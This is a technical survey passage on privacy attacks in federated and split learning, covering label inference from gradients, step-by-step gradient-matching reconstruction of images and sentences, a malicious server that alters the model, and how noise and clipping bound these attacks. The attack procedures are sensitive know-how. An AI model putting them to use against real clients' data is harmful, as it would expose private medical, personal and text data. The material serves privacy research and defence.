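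Even this much noise did little to hide the labels because it was spread over many dimensions. Each gradient had 1,600 entries, but the two classes differed almost entirely along one line. When the squared length of the noise is 20 times that of the longest gradient, the noise's standard deviation along any one line is only √(20/1,600), or about 11%, of that gradient's length. Nearly all of the noise falls in the other 1,599 dimensions, where it disturbs training but hardly hides the label.

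Li and colleagues' first alternative, max_norm, adds noise only along the line of each gradient. It adds enough that the noisy gradient's average squared length equals the squared length of the longest gradient in the batch. In the example with lengths of 0.98 and 0.02, the non-buyer's gradient receives noise about 49 times its length, which often reverses its direction. The buyer's gradient receives none because it is the longest. The method worked well against both attacks, but it has no setting for the amount of protection, and they warn that an attack they had not considered might break it.

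The second alternative, Marvell, chooses different noise for the two classes. It makes the two distributions of noisy gradients as similar as possible within a fixed allowance for the total noise. Li and colleagues measure the difference between the distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data distinguish one distribution from another. If the divergences in the two directions add up to D, with D below 4, they prove that no attack based on a single gradient can have an AUC above

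1/2 + √D/2 − D/8.

For D = 0.1 this limit is 0.65, and for D = 1 it is 0.875. Marvell finds the best noise by assuming that the gradients of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and it puts extra noise along the line between the two class averages. At its strongest tested setting on ISIC, Marvell brought both attacks close to an AUC of 0.5. It almost always leaked less than ordinary Gaussian noise for the same model quality.

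The advertiser returns a new gradient for the same user in every pass through the data. If each gradient has fresh noise, the platform could average them to reduce the noise, as a server can with uploads from one long run. Li and colleagues left open whether an attacker could use gradients from earlier passes, so their results apply to an attacker who looks at one training step at a time.

They also argue that differential privacy doesn't apply here, because both companies know which users are in each batch and the advertiser can't average over them. This is a good objection to definitions that hide whether a person took part, but a local guarantee can protect the label by requiring that "bought" and "did not buy" produce similar distributions of returned gradients. For one user, the two possible gradients are (p − 1)∇h and p∇h, which differ by ∇h however rare purchases are, so noise calibrated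 to this difference protects buyers and non-buyers equally.

That protection needs a lot of noise. To reach an ε of about 1 for one returned gradient, the noise on every entry must be about 3.75 times the maximum length of ∇h. Repeated passes through the data would require more.

### Two-party attacks since then

Later research mostly used other attacks. Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, grouped the returned gradients by direction. The attacker needs one labelled example per class to match the groups to classes, but may need none when the class sizes are very unequal. Liu and Lyu reported accuracy close to 100% in various settings and said the attack remained accurate under differential privacy and gradient compression.

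Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, got much worse results from clustering gradients. Even on handwritten digits with two parties, accuracy was very low and sometimes below random guessing. This conflicts with the earlier result, so how well gradient clustering works may depend heavily on the setup. An attacker who could see the gradients of the class scores could still infer labels from their signs.

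Most of their paper concerns attacks that use the outputs of the feature holder's own layers instead of the gradients. Under differentially private noise, clipping and compression alike, these attacks became less accurate when the label holder ran more of the network's layers. Without those defences, moving three layers to the label holder cut one attack's accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 73% to 21%, but another's only from 84% to 65%. Moving layers may not stop attacks that use gradients, since Li and colleagues found that labels still leaked from the gradient at the first layer.

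Liu and colleagues also argue that output-based attacks work only when the labels match natural groups in the features. They replaced the original labels with broader ones, such as odd and even digits, and reported that accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 86% to 17%. Much of this fall comes from rescaling. To compare a two-class task with a ten-class one, they divided the two-class accuracy by five, so even a perfect attack would score only 20%. The 17% corresponds to an actual accuracy of 85%, almost the same as with the original labels. On house numbers, the same attack fell to the level of guessing, so their argument has better support there.

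*LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines features and gradients. The feature holder sorts its examples into as many groups as there are classes and tries different ways of assigning labels to the groups. For each assignment, it trains a copy of the model for one round and compares the resulting gradient with the gradient from the real training. It then picks the assignment whose gradient is closest in direction to the real one.

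With two classes, there are only two possible label assignments, and their gradients point in very different directions. On a breast cancer dataset with a neural network split between the parties, the similarity was 0.87 for the correct assignment and −0.70 for the wrong one, on a scale from −1 to 1. To defeat the attack, noise has to make the wrong assignment score higher. Jiang and colleagues found that Laplace noise of 0.1 considerably reduced the model's accuracy but left the attack accurate, while larger noise defeated it. They didn't test clipping, but shrinking the whole gradient by a single factor wouldn't affect the attack, because the comparison ignores the gradient's length.

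They also tested a defence in which the label holder secretly swaps the labels during training. It failed on a credit dataset with about ten times as many negative labels as positive ones, because the attacker could assign the rare label to the smaller group. Gradient noise can't prevent this kind of inference, because the attacker uses only its own features and general knowledge of how common the label is.

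On the credit data, the attack's accuracy was between 81% and 94%, but the classes are in a ratio of ten to one, so always guessing the common label would score 91%. The accuracy figures also don't show how many of the rare positive cases the attacker found. Neither of the 2026 papers tested Li and colleagues' length attack, so they don't show how well it works against clipping and noise together.

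### Privacy loss for individual examples

The examples so far suggest that poorly learned data are more exposed because their gradients are longer. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) measured this directly for DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with central differential privacy. In DP-SGD, a trusted trainer clips each example's gradient to C, sums the gradients in each batch and adds noise to the total.

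The usual calculation of ε assumes that every example's gradient has length C at every step. Yu and colleagues instead used each example's actual gradient length whenever it was below C. At each step, they compared the distribution of the noisy sum with and without that example, then added up the privacy loss over the training run. This gives each example its own ε, conditional on the sequence of models that the run produced. The method changes only how ε is calculated, so the usual worst-case guarantee still holds.

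On CIFAR-10, the individual ε values ranged from 1.0 to the worst-case limit of 7.8, and about 35% of the examples reached that limit. On handwritten digits, an easier task, only about 3% did. Examples that the trained model predicted badly had larger ε values. The correlation between an example's ε and the logarithm of its final loss was above 0.9 on all the datasets.

Average ε also differed between groups. In CIFAR-10, it was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest. Yu and colleagues also trained a model to predict gender from photographs of faces, and average ε was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

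How well the model has learned a group is a better guide to its exposure than the group's size. CIFAR-10 has the same number of examples in every class, so cats are hard to recognise there but not rare. In the face data, the group with the lowest accuracy was the smallest, with about 2,000 images, but the group with the highest accuracy was the second smallest, with about 2,800. The largest group had about 7,000.

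Rarity can still cause a model to learn a class badly. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) explains that under-represented groups produce larger gradients, so clipping reduces their influence more and makes the model less accurate for them. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) tested this on handwritten digits with few eights, whose gradients had an average length of over 100 in private training. Giving such examples more weight is a common way to improve accuracy, but Yu and colleagues warn that it would widen the privacy gap. They suggest collecting more data from the exposed groups instead.

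These values of ε are for central differential privacy, so they don't apply to a server that receives each client's upload separately. The underlying reason still applies, because the same noise hides a large gradient less well than a small one.

### What a formal bound does for rare classes

Local differential privacy covers every pair of datasets, so it gives every class the same guarantee, however rare or badly learned the class is. Some classes can still be more exposed than others in practice, within the limit that ε and δ set, but the differences can be large only if that limit is loose.

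The table shows how often the best possible test could tell a single upload from pure noise, both for a short gradient from well-learned data and for one long enough to reach the clipping norm. The last column gives the limit for any two datasets. As before, both possibilities are equally likely at the start.

| σ/C | Gradient of length 0.1C | Gradient of length C | Limit for any two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
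| 0.1 | 69% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 52% | 69% | 84% |
| 7.5 | 50.3% | 53% | 55% |

At the weakest setting, the long gradient is almost certain to be detected, while the short one is often missed. At the strongest setting, where ε is about 1, their chances of detection differ by less than three percentage points.

Classes can be equally exposed and still poorly protected. A client could make its classes more equal by lowering C, because even well-learned data would then produce gradients long enough to clip. Yu and colleagues also note that a small clipping norm reduces the variation between examples. Suppose the client in the first table lowered both C and σ from 0.1 to 0.05. All three activities would then have a 38% chance of being named from one upload. The well-learned activity would become more exposed, and the other two would be no better protected. To protect every class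 better, the client has to raise the ratio of σ to C.

The guarantee also holds when the class is rare, but how much it protects a patient depends on how strict it is. Suppose 1% of patients have an illness, and a server tries to infer whether a particular patient has it. If we ignore the small failure probability δ, an upload with ε = 1 can raise the server's estimate from 1% to at most 2.7%. With ε = 10, it could raise it to 99.6%.

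## What noise and clipping do to input reconstruction

A server may also try to reconstruct the inputs, such as the scan behind a diagnosis or the sentence someone typed. Noise usually prevents this at levels that still let the server infer many labels. But some of the tested attacks would have failed even without noise, and a server that alters the model can recover far more than one that only observes.

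### Gradient matching

The classic method is gradient matching, which the 2019 attack DLG introduced. The server has the model, so it can calculate the gradient that any image would produce. It looks for an image that produces the gradient it received:

1. Fill a dummy image with random numbers and give it a label.
2. Calculate the gradient that the dummy produces on the server's own copy of the model.
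3. Measure the distance between this gradient and the client's.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then return to step 2.

If g is the client's gradient and L the loss, the server is looking for the dummy x′ with label y′ that minimises

‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖².

When the distance gets close to zero, the dummy often resembles the client's image. For a batch, the server adjusts several dummies at once.

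Input reconstruction has many more unknowns than label inference. To count labels on CIFAR-100, an attacker needs 100 bias entries, and the counts are whole numbers, so rounding removes small errors. A single CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a batch of 16 224-by-224-pixel images has about 2.4 million. Most of these values must be roughly right for an image to be recognisable, and each one affects the gradient only slightly.

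Suppose a client trains a newly initialized 100-class model on a single photograph and adds noise of 0.01 to the gradient. The bias entry for the true class is about −0.99, so the noise is too small to hide the label. If the first layer is fully connected and one of its neurons has a bias gradient of 0.05, a pixel with value 0.6 gives that neuron a weight gradient of 0.03. Dividing 0.03 by 0.05 recovers the pixel exactly without noise, but with noise the result is typically off by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The server can reduce this error by averaging over many neurons, but in a mixed batch each neuron's gradient usually combines several images.

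Clipping alone would not help in this example, because the division cancels the scaling.

### What correct labels add

Gradient matching works much better when the server already has the right labels. If the dummy batch leaves out a class that the client's batch contained, the dummy's bias entry for that class is positive whatever its pixels look like. If the client's entry is negative, no dummy images can match it.

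Gat and Sharif measured the effect on batches of four CIFAR-100 photographs, using a small untrained network and a published gradient-matching attack that ran for 24,000 steps. They ran the attack with labels from either LLG or their own label-inference method, LLBG, repeating each test 100 times. The network used Tanh activations, which break LLG's assumptions, so LLG got fewer than half the labels right.

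| Measure | Labels from LLG | Labels from LLBG |
|---|---|---|
| Labels correct | 45% | 100% |
| Structural similarity (SSIM; 1 means identical) | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Mean squared pixel error | 0.042 | 0.014 |

The two conditions differed only in their labels, so the labels account for the improvement. With LLG's labels, the attack usually produced a passable picture where the label was right. Where the label was wrong, it produced noise or repeated one of the other pictures.

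Neither condition included a defence, and the gain might be smaller when a client adds noise. Still, an attacker who can infer the labels despite the noise has one fewer obstacle to reconstructing the images.

### Sentences from a shared update

Gradient matching suits text less well than images, because a word can't change by a small amount. Attacks on text therefore tend to propose whole words or sentences and check them against the gradient. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* and tested it with and without noise.

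The attacker is an honest-but-curious client, not the server. Every client receives the shared model before and after each round, so the attacker can work out the average gradient and subtract its own contribution to get the average of the other clients' gradients. Its task is harder than the server's because it never sees another client's individual upload.

The attacker first lists the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the other participants trained on. It assembles these into candidate sentences and keeps the ones whose gradients fit the average gradient. It then subtracts the gradients of these sentences, which makes the remaining sentences easier to detect, and searches again.

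The defence tests used Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million parameters. Four other clients each had 32 film-review sentences, cut to at most 16 tokens. Without a defence, the attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and reported no false ones. It found 51 in the first pass and 49 more after subtracting those. It still recovered 100 with clipping alone, but none with Gaussian noise at any noise level tested.

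The clipping result is expected, since the attacker already fits a scale to each sentence's gradient. The noise result is harder to interpret because Shrikanth and colleagues give the noise levels only on a chart axis and don't report the clipping norm, ε, or the model's accuracy under noise. Readers therefore can't tell whether the noise that stopped the attack would leave a useful model.

The attack may also be unusually sensitive to noise. In Pythia, unused tokens have a gradient of exactly zero in the input layer, so the attacker finds the used tokens by looking for non-zero entries. Even tiny noise makes every entry non-zero, which would expand the attacker's list to the model's entire vocabulary. An attacker who expected noise could look for unusually large entries instead, much as Shrikanth and colleagues already do for models without exact zeros. Similarly, their attack recovered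 nothing when the server used a different rule for updating the model, but they caution that an attack designed for that rule might succeed.

Some text may also have leaked even when exact recovery was zero, because a sentence counts only if every token is right and in the right order. In other tests on company emails, the attacker recovered names, addresses and phone numbers. An attempt that got one word wrong would count as a failure even if it contained the whole phone number. Shrikanth and colleagues measured partial overlap in their tests without noise but don't report it for the tests with noise.

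### A server that alters the model

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovered recognisable images from gradients that clients had clipped and noised, at a stated ε of 10. A malicious server adds layers in front of the model it sends to the victim, so that each image leaves its trace in a separate part of the gradient. The added layers also blank out the background, which leaves more of the clipped gradient for the main subject, and they help the server estimate the noise and filter it out.

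The tests used batches of 16 images, a large image network (ResNet101), and one upload per attack. The scores below are for ImageNet photographs and use a variant of structural similarity, where 1 again means identical. You et al. took the other four attacks from earlier research.

| Attack | What the server does | No protection | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Alters the model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
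| Fowl and colleagues | Alters the model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Alters the model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Yin and colleagues | Only observes | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Wei and colleagues | Only observes | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

An image of random pixels scored 0.21. The new attack scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on the other three datasets (CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 and a collection of flower photographs).

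The test gives little evidence about whether noise stops a server that only observes, because attacks by such a server could not reconstruct a batch of 16 large photographs even without noise. The two older attacks that alter the model are better evidence that noise can prevent reconstruction, since they produced perfect copies without it and results no better than random pixels with it. But the new attack succeeded against the same noise, so the failure of the older ones did not mean the images were safe.

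You et al. compared the new attack's reconstructions with images whose backgrounds they had already removed, so the score of 0.84 measures how well the attack recovered the main subject, not the whole photograph. Some reconstructions showed nothing recognisable, and larger batches and smaller values of ε lowered the quality. The attack needs the gradient of a single training step and a client that accepts a model with extra parts, and You et al. tested it only on images. They suggest that clients check for such parts, but admit that these are hard to tell apart from legitimate ones that happen to be inactive. The attack would not show in the model's performance, because the server discards the victim's upload and makes the extra layers nearly inactive for everyone else. One network reached 78.0% accuracy with the attack and 78.2% without it.

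The stated ε of 10 is misleading. You and colleagues set the noise with the rule

σ = 2C/(m·ε),

where m is the size of the smallest client's dataset. With C = 10, m = 1,000 and ε = 10, σ is 0.002. The rule has no term for the number of rounds, so the budget covers one upload, not a whole training run.

Dividing by 1,000 would make sense if the client clipped 1,000 examples separately, averaged them, and wanted to hide one. In the paper's procedure, the client clips the gradient of the whole batch, so a different batch can move the upload by up to 2C, or 20. By Balle and Wang's condition, the local ε of one upload is then about 50 million at the paper's δ of 0.01. Even if the client clipped the 16 images separately and wanted to hide only one, ε would be about 200,000. A local ε of about 10 needs noise roughly as large as C, thousands of times more than the paper used. The experiment therefore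 shows that a small amount of noise doesn't stop a malicious server, but not that an attacker can defeat a real local guarantee of ε = 10.

### Very large budgets in medical imaging

Differential privacy can stop a particular attack even when the privacy budget is very large. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) trained models with central differential privacy on three medical datasets: 1.3 million scans of various kinds, 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and 131 liver scans. For each budget, they compared the highest success rate theory allows with that of an actual attack. They counted an image as reconstructed if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%.

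These results are for the 1.3 million scans. The model's score is a correlation between its predictions and the true labels, so random predictions would score 0%.

| ε | Model's score | Limit for a worst-case attacker | Success of the tested attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 71.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 70.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 32 | 70.0% | 13% | 0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0% |

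The worst-case attacker already has the target image and only has to match it to the model, which takes very little information. The attacker in the last column can alter the model but doesn't know what the images show, so it has to recover the picture from the gradient. Ziller and colleagues point out that revealing whether someone's scan was in the training data takes one bit, while an image can contain several million bits.

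The journal version, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), concludes that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. This is reasonable, since the noise stopped this attack with almost no loss in model performance. The zeros are weaker evidence about future attacks because they describe only one strong attack, and an attack by You and colleagues later recovered images through noise that had defeated two earlier ones. At a privacy budget of a trillion, the worst-case limit is still 100%, so the theory does not rule out a better attack. The small performance loss also depends on a trusted party adding the noise centrally.

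### Limits that hold for every attack

A formal bound on reconstruction error covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, proved one for attackers whose guesses are right on average, which statisticians call unbiased. If the secret is a number within a range of width R, the mean squared error of such an attacker is at least

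(R²/4) / (e^ε − 1).

Here ε is the privacy budget under Rényi differential privacy, a related definition, and it equals (2C/σ)² for one clipped and noised upload. With ε = 2, an attacker's estimate of a number between 0 and 100 is typically off by at least 20. That would protect someone's age quite well, but the same budget gives little protection against an attacker who only wants to know whether that person took part.

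For images this bound is loose. With σ = C and pixel values between 0 and 1, it allows a typical error as small as 0.07 per pixel, at which a reconstructed image would still be clear. Guo and colleagues therefore derived a tighter bound for each training example from Fisher information, which measures how much a tiny change in that example would shift the distribution of the resulting models.

They tested the bounds on a simple model that tells handwritten zeros from ones. With enough noise for a Rényi budget of about 2.5, the model was still 99.95% accurate, and the tighter bound indicated that no training image was at risk. They then cut the noise to a thousandth of that level and ran an attack that was given the target's label and every other training image. The attack reconstructed some images perfectly and failed on others, and the bound predicted well which images it would recover.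 In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the least protected images were ones that even people would struggle to classify, which fits the earlier finding that poorly learned examples are more exposed.

The main weakness of these results is that they cover only unbiased attackers. An attacker who has a good idea of what digits or faces look like will favour plausible images, and can do better than the bound allows. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) removes this restriction. Its attacker sees every noisy update during central training, has all the other training examples, and knows how such images are distributed.

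They first limit how many bits of information the updates can carry about one example. They then use rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of how accurately a given number of bits can describe something, to turn this into a minimum error. In the simplest case, where an image consists of m independent and equally uncertain Gaussian numbers and the updates reveal at most b bits about it,

error relative to guessing the average image ≥ 2^(−b/m).

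A ratio of 1 means the attacker learned nothing useful from training, and lower ratios mean better reconstructions are possible. Real images are less regular, so Bourne and Allison estimated their uncertainty from samples. At ε = 8, the minimum ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four image datasets they tested. At ε = 16, it was 0.51 on photographs of faces, and the model was 96.1% accurate, about one percentage point below the version without privacy.

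A ratio of 0.51 doesn't rule out a recognisable picture. Gat and Sharif's better reconstructions had a typical pixel error of about 0.12. Pixel values in such photographs usually differ from the average image by roughly 0.25, so those reconstructions had a ratio of around one half. The bound also applies only to the average over all images. Bourne and Allison warn that it doesn't prevent more accurate reconstruction of particular records or groups, and in their tests the reconstruction errors for some individual images fell below it.

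### Does protecting images also protect labels?

The reconstruction bounds do not directly establish how well noise and clipping protect labels. Guo and colleagues treat the label as public and protect only the image, because their error measure suits continuous values. Bourne and Allison measure error relative to what an attacker could guess without the model, and a label can be easy to guess in advance.

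Their way of counting bits can still be used to compare the two. For a single Gaussian upload, the limit on the information it carries is

C² / (2σ² · ln 2) bits.

This holds for a local upload too, because a clipped gradient is never longer than C. Naming one of nine equally likely activities takes about 3.2 bits. The table compares this task with reconstructing an image, assuming that 100 independent numbers describe the image. The last two columns are for a single-class batch. The "simple attack" picks the activity with the lowest entry in the bias gradient. Its column assumes that the model has learned the activity poorly and that the client uploads only the bias gradient, clipped to C. The final column is an upper limit on how often any attack can be right, calculated with Fano's inequality, which relates the information available to the chance of a correct guess. Random guessing would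 be right 11% of the time.

| σ/C | Local ε | Most bits per upload | Lowest possible image error, relative to guessing | Activity named by the simple attack | Activity named, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 284 | 72 | 61% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | about 24 | 2.9 | 98% | 73% | 97% |
| 1 | about 10 | 0.7 | 99.5% | 38% | 52% |
| 7.5 | about 1 | 0.01 | over 99.9% | 13% | 16% |

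A privacy budget that protects images can therefore leave labels exposed. At σ = 0.5C, the upload is almost useless for reconstructing the image, yet the server can identify the activity nearly three times out of four. The client needs a budget nearer to 1 to keep the server's label guesses close to random. The image errors depend on the assumption of 100 numbers, but the gap would be wider for more detailed images.

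Gat and Sharif's noise tests support the same conclusion. With σ = 0.1 and C = 1, LLBG still recovered 75% of the labels in a batch of 128 photographs. One such upload carries at most 72 bits, or about half a bit per photograph. That is far too little to reproduce the pictures, and too little to list all 128 labels if each were drawn independently from 100 classes. LLBG could score so well because three quarters of the batch came from two classes.

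These limits also hold when the server is malicious, because the client still clips the whole gradient to C before adding noise, whatever layers the server adds. With σ = C, one upload can carry at most 0.7 bits, however the server alters the model. You et al. used noise so small compared with C that the same formula allows 18 million bits, which is more than enough for 16 pictures.

The limits for images are much weaker in two situations. If a client keeps training on the same data, the bits from each upload can add up, so a hundred uploads with σ = C could reveal as much as one with σ = 0.1C. An attacker who already has a shortlist needs only ten bits to pick one photograph out of 1,000, so finding out which of several known scans a hospital used is no harder than identifying a label.

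## What stronger local privacy costs in accuracy

A client needs a local ε of about 1 to keep the server's label guesses close to chance, which means adding noise 7.5 times as large as the clipping norm to every entry of its upload. The server trains the model on these uploads, so the noise also reduces the model's accuracy. The size of the reduction depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many clients the server averages over.

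### How the noise grows with the model

Suppose the gradient has d entries and the client adds noise with standard deviation σ to each. The squares of the noise values add up to about dσ², so the noise has length about σ√d. Clipping limits the gradient's length to C, regardless of d.

When the server averages the uploads of n clients, their independent noise partly cancels and its length shrinks by a factor of √n. The averaged gradient is still at most C long, and it is shorter if the clients' gradients point in different directions. Therefore

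noise length ÷ longest possible update = (σ/C) · √(d/n).

The two lengths are equal when n = d · (σ/C)². The table gives the noise length as a multiple of C for a sensor model with 178,000 parameters and an image model with 20 million.

| Model | σ/C | One client | Average of 10 | Average of 10,000 | Clients needed for equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1 | 422 | 134 | 4.2 | 178,000 |
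| Sensor | 7.5 | 3,170 | 1,000 | 32 | 10 million |
| Image | 1 | 4,470 | 1,410 | 45 | 20 million |
| Image | 7.5 | 33,500 | 10,600 | 335 | 1.1 billion |

An attacker who wants labels reads the bias gradient, which has six entries in a six-class model. The noise on those entries has a norm of about 2.4σ, however many parameters the rest of the model has. Adding parameters therefore makes training harder without adding noise to the entries the attacker reads, although those entries may then make up a smaller part of the clipped gradient. Adding clients helps training but doesn't help an attacker who looks at one client's upload.

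A model can still learn when the noise is longer than the update. If the server takes a step of size η, the loss changes on average by about

−η‖g‖² + (η²/2) · (gᵀHg + s² · tr H),

where g is the averaged gradient and s is the noise left on each entry after averaging. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves, and tr H is the curvature summed over all the parameters. Random noise is as likely to point downhill as uphill, so it does harm only through the curvature. In many of a large model's directions the loss is almost flat, and noise there matters little.

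Smaller steps don't help if the client has a fixed total privacy budget, even though the harm per step is proportional to η² and the progress to η. Halving η doubles the number of rounds the server needs, and keeping the same total ε over twice the rounds doubles s². Each step then does half as much harm, but there are twice as many steps, so the total harm stays the same.

### A sensor model with ten clients

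*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, the study of client identification, also measured accuracy over a wide range of noise levels. It used UCI HAR, which contains 10,299 phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities. Each recording comes as 561 ready-made features. The researchers divided the data unevenly among ten clients, so that some had mostly one or two activities. In each of 20 rounds, a client made five passes through its data, clipped the total change in its model to C = 1 and added noise.

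The network has about 178,000 parameters, like the sensor model above. The table adds the length of the noise after averaging, which assumes clients of equal size, and the local ε from Balle and Wang's condition at δ = 0.00001.

| σ | Accuracy (%) | Noise length ÷ C | ε, one upload | ε, all 20 uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.05 | 94.2 | 6.7 | about 970 | about 16,800 |
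| 0.1 | 93.0 | 13 | about 284 | about 4,380 |
| 0.2 | 89.6 | 27 | about 92 | about 1,190 |
| 0.5 | 66.5 | 67 | about 24 | about 235 |
| 1 | 38.2 | 134 | about 10 | about 77 |

At σ = 0.1, accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, even though the noise vector was 13 times as long as the longest possible update. The ready-made features probably helped, because even a network with partly random weights can separate activities that the features already distinguish well. The network also rescales each hidden layer's outputs, which limits how much noisy weights can inflate them.

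The settings that preserved accuracy gave almost no formal privacy. The paper recommends σ between 0.1 and 0.2, which gives an ε between 92 and 284 for a single upload. At σ = 1, where ε is still about 10 per upload, the model's accuracy fell by 56 points and it recognised fewer than 40% of recordings. The paper acknowledges that its recommended settings give only loose guarantees, and suggests that meaningful privacy budgets need σ above 0.5 or longer training. However, longer training on the same data would weaken the guarantee by raising ε.

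More clients could make up for more noise. To match the noise in the σ = 0.2 row, where accuracy was 89.6%, a federation with σ = 1 would need about 250 clients with similar data. With σ = 7.5, which gives an ε of about 1 for one upload, it would need about 14,000. For an ε of about 1 over all 20 rounds, it would need σ of about 33.5 and about 280,000 clients. These numbers are far below the 10 million in the first table because this model can learn from updates that are mostly noise.

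The attack in the paper doesn't show how much noise a client needs. The server trained classifiers on the first eight rounds of uploads, then tried to identify the sender of each later upload. Without a defence, it identified almost every sender correctly. Clipping alone reduced its accuracy to 12.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten clients. With noise added, accuracy was between 14.8% and 16.4%, so the noise had no measurable benefit.

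The researchers explain that clients' updates differ in length and that clipping removes this difference. However, their attacker already rescales every upload to the same length, so clipping should barely change the classifier's input. Clipping may instead have changed the course of federated training, so that later uploads no longer resembled those the classifier was trained on.

In either case, the result doesn't carry over to labels, because clipping preserves the signs and ratios that label attacks use.

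### Digits and photographs

The same ratio of noise to clipping norm had very different effects in the two image experiments from earlier sections. The digit runs probably averaged updates from 100 of 750 clients in each round, as in a related experiment by Wainakh and colleagues. Gat and Sharif do not describe any averaging over clients for their photograph models.

| Data | Clients averaged | σ/C | Local ε, one upload | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) |
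|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Probably 100 | 0.01 | above 20,000 | 93.3 | 89 |
| Digits (MNIST) | Probably 100 | 0.02 | above 5,000 | 93.3 | 86.1 |
| Digits (MNIST) | Probably 100 | 0.1 | about 284 | 93.3 | at most 52.4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | None described | 0.01 | about 20,900 | 70.6 | 26.4 and 32.6 (two runs) |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | None described | 0.1 | about 284 | 70.6 | 1.0 |
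| Activities (UCI HAR) | 10 | 0.1 | about 284 | 94.4 | 93.0 |
| Activities (UCI HAR) | 10 | 1 | about 10 | 94.4 | 38.2 |

At σ/C = 0.1, the activity model lost 1.4 points, the digit model at least 41, and the photograph model everything it had learned.

Model size explains much of the gap between the activity and photograph models. VGG19, the photograph network, has 20 million parameters in its convolutional layers alone. Without averaging, noise at σ/C = 0.01 is about 45 times as long as the longest possible update, which falls between the rows for σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5 in the activity table. At σ/C = 0.1 it is 450 times as long. By this arithmetic, averaging over 100 clients would have made noise at σ/C = 0.1 no more harmful than one client's noise at 0.01, which had already reduced the model's accuracy by more than half.

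Clipping to 1 probably caused much of the accuracy loss in the digit result, because it shortens the updates, which slows learning unless the server takes larger steps. The length of the noise doesn't explain the loss. The digit network is small, probably with fewer than 20,000 parameters, so after averaging over 100 clients the noise would be at most about 1.4 times as long as C. In the same tests, noise of 0.1 without clipping lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. Wainakh and colleagues didn't test clipping alone, so we can't separate its effect from that of the noise.

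### Budgets that protect one example

Many papers report useful models with what they call local differential privacy at an ε of 10 or less, but most of these guarantees protect less than a client's whole dataset.

You et al. cite two papers to argue that local noise badly harms models even at ε = 10. They report that loss rose by 120%, 85% and 57% at ε = 6, 8 and 10 in one paper, and that accuracy fell by 52%, 27% and 24% at ε = 1, 5 and 10 in the other. They describe these results as worst cases and don't say what each ε protects.

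The loss figures refer to *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Wei, Li et al., 2019). The 2019 version tests handwritten digit recognition with 50 clients and 25 rounds at ε = 50, 60 and 100, so the figures for ε = 6, 8 and 10 presumably come from the later journal version that You et al. cite. The loss can also rise sharply with little change in accuracy. If it rises 120%, from 0.10 to 0.22, the typical probability given to the right digit drops only from about 90% to 80%, and the model may still classify almost every image correctly.

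Wei and colleagues assume an honest server and outside attackers, and they set the noise to hide one of a client's m examples. For a client with 1,000 examples, their rule gives σ of about 0.0006C for one upload at ε = 10 and δ = 0.01. Against a server trying to learn what the dataset as a whole contains, the same noise gives a local ε of about five million.

Their analysis does explain why longer training can make a private model worse. They prove that after T rounds the remaining gap to the best possible loss is at most

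Pᵀ · Θ + (κ₁T/ε + κ₀T²/ε²) · (1 − Pᵀ).

Θ is the initial gap and P is a number below 1, so the first term shrinks with every round. The second term grows because the noise must increase with the number of rounds, so an intermediate number of rounds is best. The constants κ₁ and κ₀ shrink as clients join or hold more data. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. It also makes σ proportional to T, although √T would be enough under the exact rule for combining uploads, so it overstates how much accuracy long training loses.

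The accuracy losses are for the method in *A Differentially Private Federated Learning Model Against Poisoning Attacks in Edge Computing* (2023), whose abstract describes its trade-off between security, efficiency and accuracy as optimal. Without knowing the number of clients and how the protected secret is defined, a reader can't infer from the 24% loss at ε = 10 how much accuracy would be lost under a local guarantee for a whole dataset.

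Recent papers also define local differential privacy narrowly. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term for datasets that differ in one example, with noise that grows with √T. If each client has 1,000 examples, hiding one takes a thousandth of the noise needed to hide them all. The number of clients needed is proportional to the square of the noise, so it drops from the 10 million in the first table to ten.

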